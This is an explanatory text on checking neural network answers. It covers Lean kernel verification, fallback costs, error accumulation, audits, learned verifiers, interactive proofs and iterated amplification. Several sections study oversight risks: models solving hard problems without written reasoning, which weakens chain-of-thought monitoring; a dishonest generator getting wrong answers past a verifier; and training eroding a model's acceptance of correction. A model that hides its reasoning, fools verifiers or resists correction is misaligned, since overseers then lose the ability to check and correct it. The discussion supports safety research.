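People still had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement is identical to a definition of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, so nobody wrote the definition to suit this proof. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians can therefore be confident in the result before they understand the argument. ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof extremely likely to be correct but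 said that no human understands it yet.

The kernel's check certifies only the proof. It doesn't apply to anything else Claude writes, such as an English explanation of the proof or another proposed theorem.

The same arrangement works with a very weak model. Peano Lab's *Training a Peano policy without trusting it* (2026) describes a small project that trains a language model to suggest tactics for proofs in basic arithmetic. Each part of the system has a limited role:

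| Part | What it may choose | What it may certify |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | One tactic at a time | Nothing |
| Tactic engine | How to change the goals and build a proof | Nothing |
| Training-data program | Which recorded proofs to train on | That the records replay correctly |
| Kernel | Whether to accept the finished proof | That the formal statement follows from the axioms |

The system keeps its own copy of the original theorem and checks the finished proof against that copy, so neither the model nor a faulty tactic can substitute an easier theorem. To generate proofs faster, the developers removed the browser interface, but they kept the original proof-checking kernel. A simplified kernel might have accepted proofs that the original would reject, and those would have gone into the training data as correct.

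On four test theorems, with one attempt at each, the trained model proved three and the untrained one proved none. Four theorems are far too few to measure how good the model is, but the three proofs are still valid. An earlier trained version failed on all four, even with four attempts at each. Those failed attempts used some computing time but produced no false theorems.

A failed search does not show whether a statement is true or false. When an attempt runs out of tactics, hits an error or reaches its time limit, Peano Lab records it as "not proved" rather than "false".

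A failed proof attempt is stronger evidence that a statement is false when the prover can prove more of the true statements of that kind. Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false. If the prover finds proofs of 80% of the true statements of that kind, a failure lowers the chance that the statement is true from 50% to 17%. If it finds proofs of only 2% of them, as it might with hard open problems, a failure lowers the chance only to 49%.

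### Using the slow procedure as a fallback

A system can answer every question by running the slow procedure whenever the network's answer fails the check. If the network costs f, the check c and the slow procedure s, and the network is right with probability p, the average cost is

f + c + (1 − p)·s = 1 + 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 102.

That is about a tenth of the computing needed to always run the slow procedure. Nine questions in ten take 2 units, and the tenth takes 1,002. Raising the network's accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore saves an average of 50 units per question, while doubling its speed saves only half a unit. Trying the network first saves computing on average whenever p·s is greater than f + c, which in this example means any accuracy above 0.2%.

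All the answers are still correct if the check is too strict, but the slow procedure runs more often. If the check rejects 5% of the network's correct answers, the slow procedure runs on 14.5% of questions instead of 10%, and the average cost rises to 147.

Many answers can't be checked quickly. A program can easily test whether an assignment satisfies a formula, or whether a resolution proof like those from NeuRes is valid. It can also easily confirm that a path leads through a maze, but confirming that no shorter path exists is harder. No quick test shows that a chess move is the best one. If the only way to check an answer is to run the slow procedure, every question takes 1,001 units and the network is useless.

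A partial check can still help. Casting out nines, for example, checks a multiplication by replacing each number with its remainder after division by 9. For 37 × 43 = 1,591, the two factors leave 1 and 7, whose product is 7, and 1,591 also leaves 7. A wrong answer of 1,581 leaves 6, so it fails. If a network's mistakes are random, about one in nine will pass. But if the network tends to swap digits, as in 1,951, every such mistake will pass, because swapping digits doesn't change the remainder.

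Another option is to rerun the questions on which the network is least confident. Suppose the system sends the least confident 20% to the slow procedure, and these include 80% of the wrong answers. The average computation per question is 201 units, and 2% of the final answers are wrong. The exact check used 102 units and left no wrong answers.

### How errors add up

Small error rates become serious when a task needs many steps. Suppose a network gets each step right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and the result is correct only if every step is. Over 100 steps, the chance of a correct result is

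0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

To get all 100 steps right 99% of the time, the network would need 99.99% accuracy at each step. With an exact check after every step, the program can repeat failed steps, so a network with 99% accuracy at each step would need only about 101 attempts on average to finish all 100.

Errors are often not independent, so accuracy on whole problems can be higher or lower than per-step accuracy suggests. If a network gets every step wrong on 1% of problems and every step right on the rest, its accuracy is 99% both per step and on whole problems. A network may also recover from a mistake, or one mistake may lead to others, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found in their analysis of imitation. Measuring accuracy on complete tasks is safer than calculating it from single steps.

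We can estimate the fast model's error rate by running the slow procedure on a random sample of questions and counting the disagreements. If 300 sampled answers contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% or more would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Showing in the same way that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million sampled answers with no mistakes.

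Small test sets therefore leave a lot of uncertainty. The last-letter model from the opening section got 4 of 200 test questions wrong, an error rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

An audit's result applies only to the kinds of questions it sampled, so it makes sense to keep auditing in case users start asking different ones. Checking a random 1% of answers with the slow procedure raises the average compute per answer from 1 unit to 11. But the network will still have made about 100 mistakes on average by the time an audit catches one, which may be acceptable for a chess program but not for one that prescribes drugs.

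Confidence estimates apply to individual answers, including those that audits skip. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90%. But calibrated estimates don't always help people decide which answers to recheck. A network that is right 90% of the time could assign 90% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated.

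Calibration is also measured as an average over familiar questions. The internalized counters of Tsilivis and colleagues became less accurate on inputs with unusual totals, and a confidence estimate tuned on ordinary inputs might well not have reflected the drop. Designers can test for this by including unusual questions in the audit, but only if they can guess what kinds of question will be unusual.

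### Less written reasoning to inspect

Internalization deliberately removes the written steps that people could inspect. Models are also coming to rely less on such steps without any training aimed at removing them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*,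 collects more evidence linking better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought, and urges AI companies to publish this relationship for their own models.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). They found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The previous best was about six minutes.

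Getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps doesn't make a model's answers less accurate. But if the model gives only an answer to a 40-minute problem, a reader can't look for the step where the argument went wrong. This hardly matters for a formal proof, because the kernel checks it the same way however the model found it. It matters most for answers that come without a proof and would take too much work to derive again.

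### When the checker is also a network

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so researchers also train networks to check reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes verifiers that judge each step in a chain of reasoning, given the problem and the earlier steps. A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one.

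Soundness errors do more damage, as a small example shows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a weak model proposes a correct next step 10% of the time. Without a verifier, it would solve the problem once in 10^20 attempts. The table shows what happens if the model retries each step until the verifier accepts a proposal or the tries run out.

| Verifier | Tries allowed per step | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Gives up |
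|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 70 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Rejects half of the correct steps | 140 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Accepts 1% of the wrong steps | 70 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |

If a verifier rejects half of the good steps, doubling the number of tries makes up for it. But more tries can't correct for a verifier that accepts 1% of the bad steps. The weak model proposes so many bad steps that about 8% of the accepted steps are wrong, and these mistakes accumulate over 20 steps.

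Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one, as in the first two rows, provided the generator has a small chance of producing a correct next step. They also bound how often the combined system returns a wrong solution or no solution. The bound on wrong solutions depends on the verifier's soundness errors.

A verifier that must never make a soundness error may have to reject many correct steps while it learns. Suppose exactly one of a million possible steps is wrong, and the verifier has not learned which. To avoid any soundness error, it has to reject every step until an expert approves it, so it may reject 999,999 correct steps. If it is allowed one soundness error, it can accept every step until an expert points out the wrong one, and it has then learned the rule after a single mistake. Balcan and colleagues show more generally that allowing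 one more soundness error can prevent an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors.

The guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. The correct rule must be among those the verifier can learn, and the problem and the earlier steps must be enough to judge each step. During training, an expert must also identify the first wrong step in each chain, unless each training problem comes with all of its correct solutions. Such a verifier may also accept a long series of valid steps that never reaches an answer.

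The verifier also has to learn from the situations its own decisions create. If it rejects a correct step, the generator may try a different approach and make a mistake the verifier has never seen. Balcan and colleagues prove that training only on an expert's recorded judgments can make the rate of soundness errors much higher for the same amount of data. Networks that imitate a search have the same problem, and the remedy is similar to DAgger.

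A generator may also try to get wrong answers accepted, or training may reward it for doing so. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) builds on work in theoretical computer science on interactive proofs, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c if the prover is honest, and rejects a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever the prover does.

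In a classic example, the prover claims that two graphs, which are networks of points and lines, are different rather than the same graph with different labels. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are the same, even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it will be right half the time. A false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

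Training a verifier doesn't usually give this kind of protection. If ℓ(x) is the probability that the verifier misjudges case x, ordinary training reduces the average of ℓ(x) over the data, but safety against a dishonest prover depends on the maximum. A verifier that wrongly accepts one faulty program in 10,000 has a tiny average loss, but a prover that finds that program can submit it every time. Repeating the check helps in the graph example because each round uses a new random choice, but it doesn't help if the verifier makes the same mistake each time.

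Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training on the worst case. But a training program can measure the worst case only on the examples it has, which may not include the most damaging one. They also prove that in one earlier version of the prover–verifier game, a verifier with the best possible strategy doesn't necessarily give a valid proof system.

### Distilling a slow process that people oversee

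Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using repeated distillation for tasks that have no exact checker and are too hard for one person to judge. The method is called iterated distillation and amplification. Its aim is a fast AI system that still does what its users want. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, summarizes it as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

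where H is a human and A[n] is the current AI model. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* starts with a simple model, A[0].

Suppose the task is to find harmful clauses in a 300-page contract. The human divides the contract among 30 copies of the model, reads their reports, asks follow-up questions and writes a conclusion. The human and the copies together are the amplified system, which is slow but can do more than either could alone. The next model learns to give the same conclusions directly. In the next round, the human can use 30 copies of this better model for a larger task, such as reviewing all of a company's contracts.

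OpenAI compares the method to expert iteration, which reinforces a training signal that already exists, such as the winner of a game. The method differs in that its tasks start without such a signal, so people build one up by breaking larger tasks into pieces that the current model can handle.

When a Lean prover trains on its own proofs, the kernel normally keeps false ones from building up. In Christiano's method, the standard is a human who relies on the previous model. If the model misses something and the human doesn't notice, the mistake goes into the next model's training data.

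A simple model shows when such mistakes accumulate. Let e_n be the error rate after round n, and suppose that

e_{n+1} = r·e_n + δ,

where δ is the error that each distillation adds and r measures how strongly the amplified system passes on existing errors. If the human splits each question into five parts and one wrong part ruins the answer, r is about 5. With δ at 0.1%, the error rate over four rounds is 0.1%, 0.6%, 3.1% and 15.6%. But if the human catches 90% of the wrong parts, r falls to 0.5, and the error rate never rises above 0.2%. Small losses at each distillation are therefore not fatal by themselves. The method fails if each round adds or magnifies errors faster than people correct them.

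Some errors may be harder to see than the ordinary mistakes in the model, which a careful person can catch. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists obstacles that might defeat the approach, including errors that amplification makes worse and that people can't easily control. Another is that some important kinds of thinking may be too large to learn safely from a human and also impossible to divide into parts. In the contract example, a clause on page 12 may be harmful only because of a definition on page 240, and neither copy would find anything wrong in its own pages. The human can ask about definitions in a second round, but only after realizing that they matter.

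One reply is that the models don't have to copy the slow process perfectly. It may be enough for each one to be competent, avoid catastrophic actions and help people find and correct its faults. If a slightly flawed model still does these things, people can use it to repair the flaws, and r stays below 1. Critics doubt that training reliably produces such a model, because training rewards outputs that look right, and the model may lose its tendency to accept correction during training.

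Christiano's supporters also suggest making each distillation safer by finding inputs on which the new model behaves badly and training it on those, proving limits on its behavior, or examining its internal workings. These methods address the worst case, which matters most for a model that will eventually work without the human. Checking a random sample of the model's answers against the slow process could measure δ in each round, but would probably miss a fault that appears in one answer in a million.
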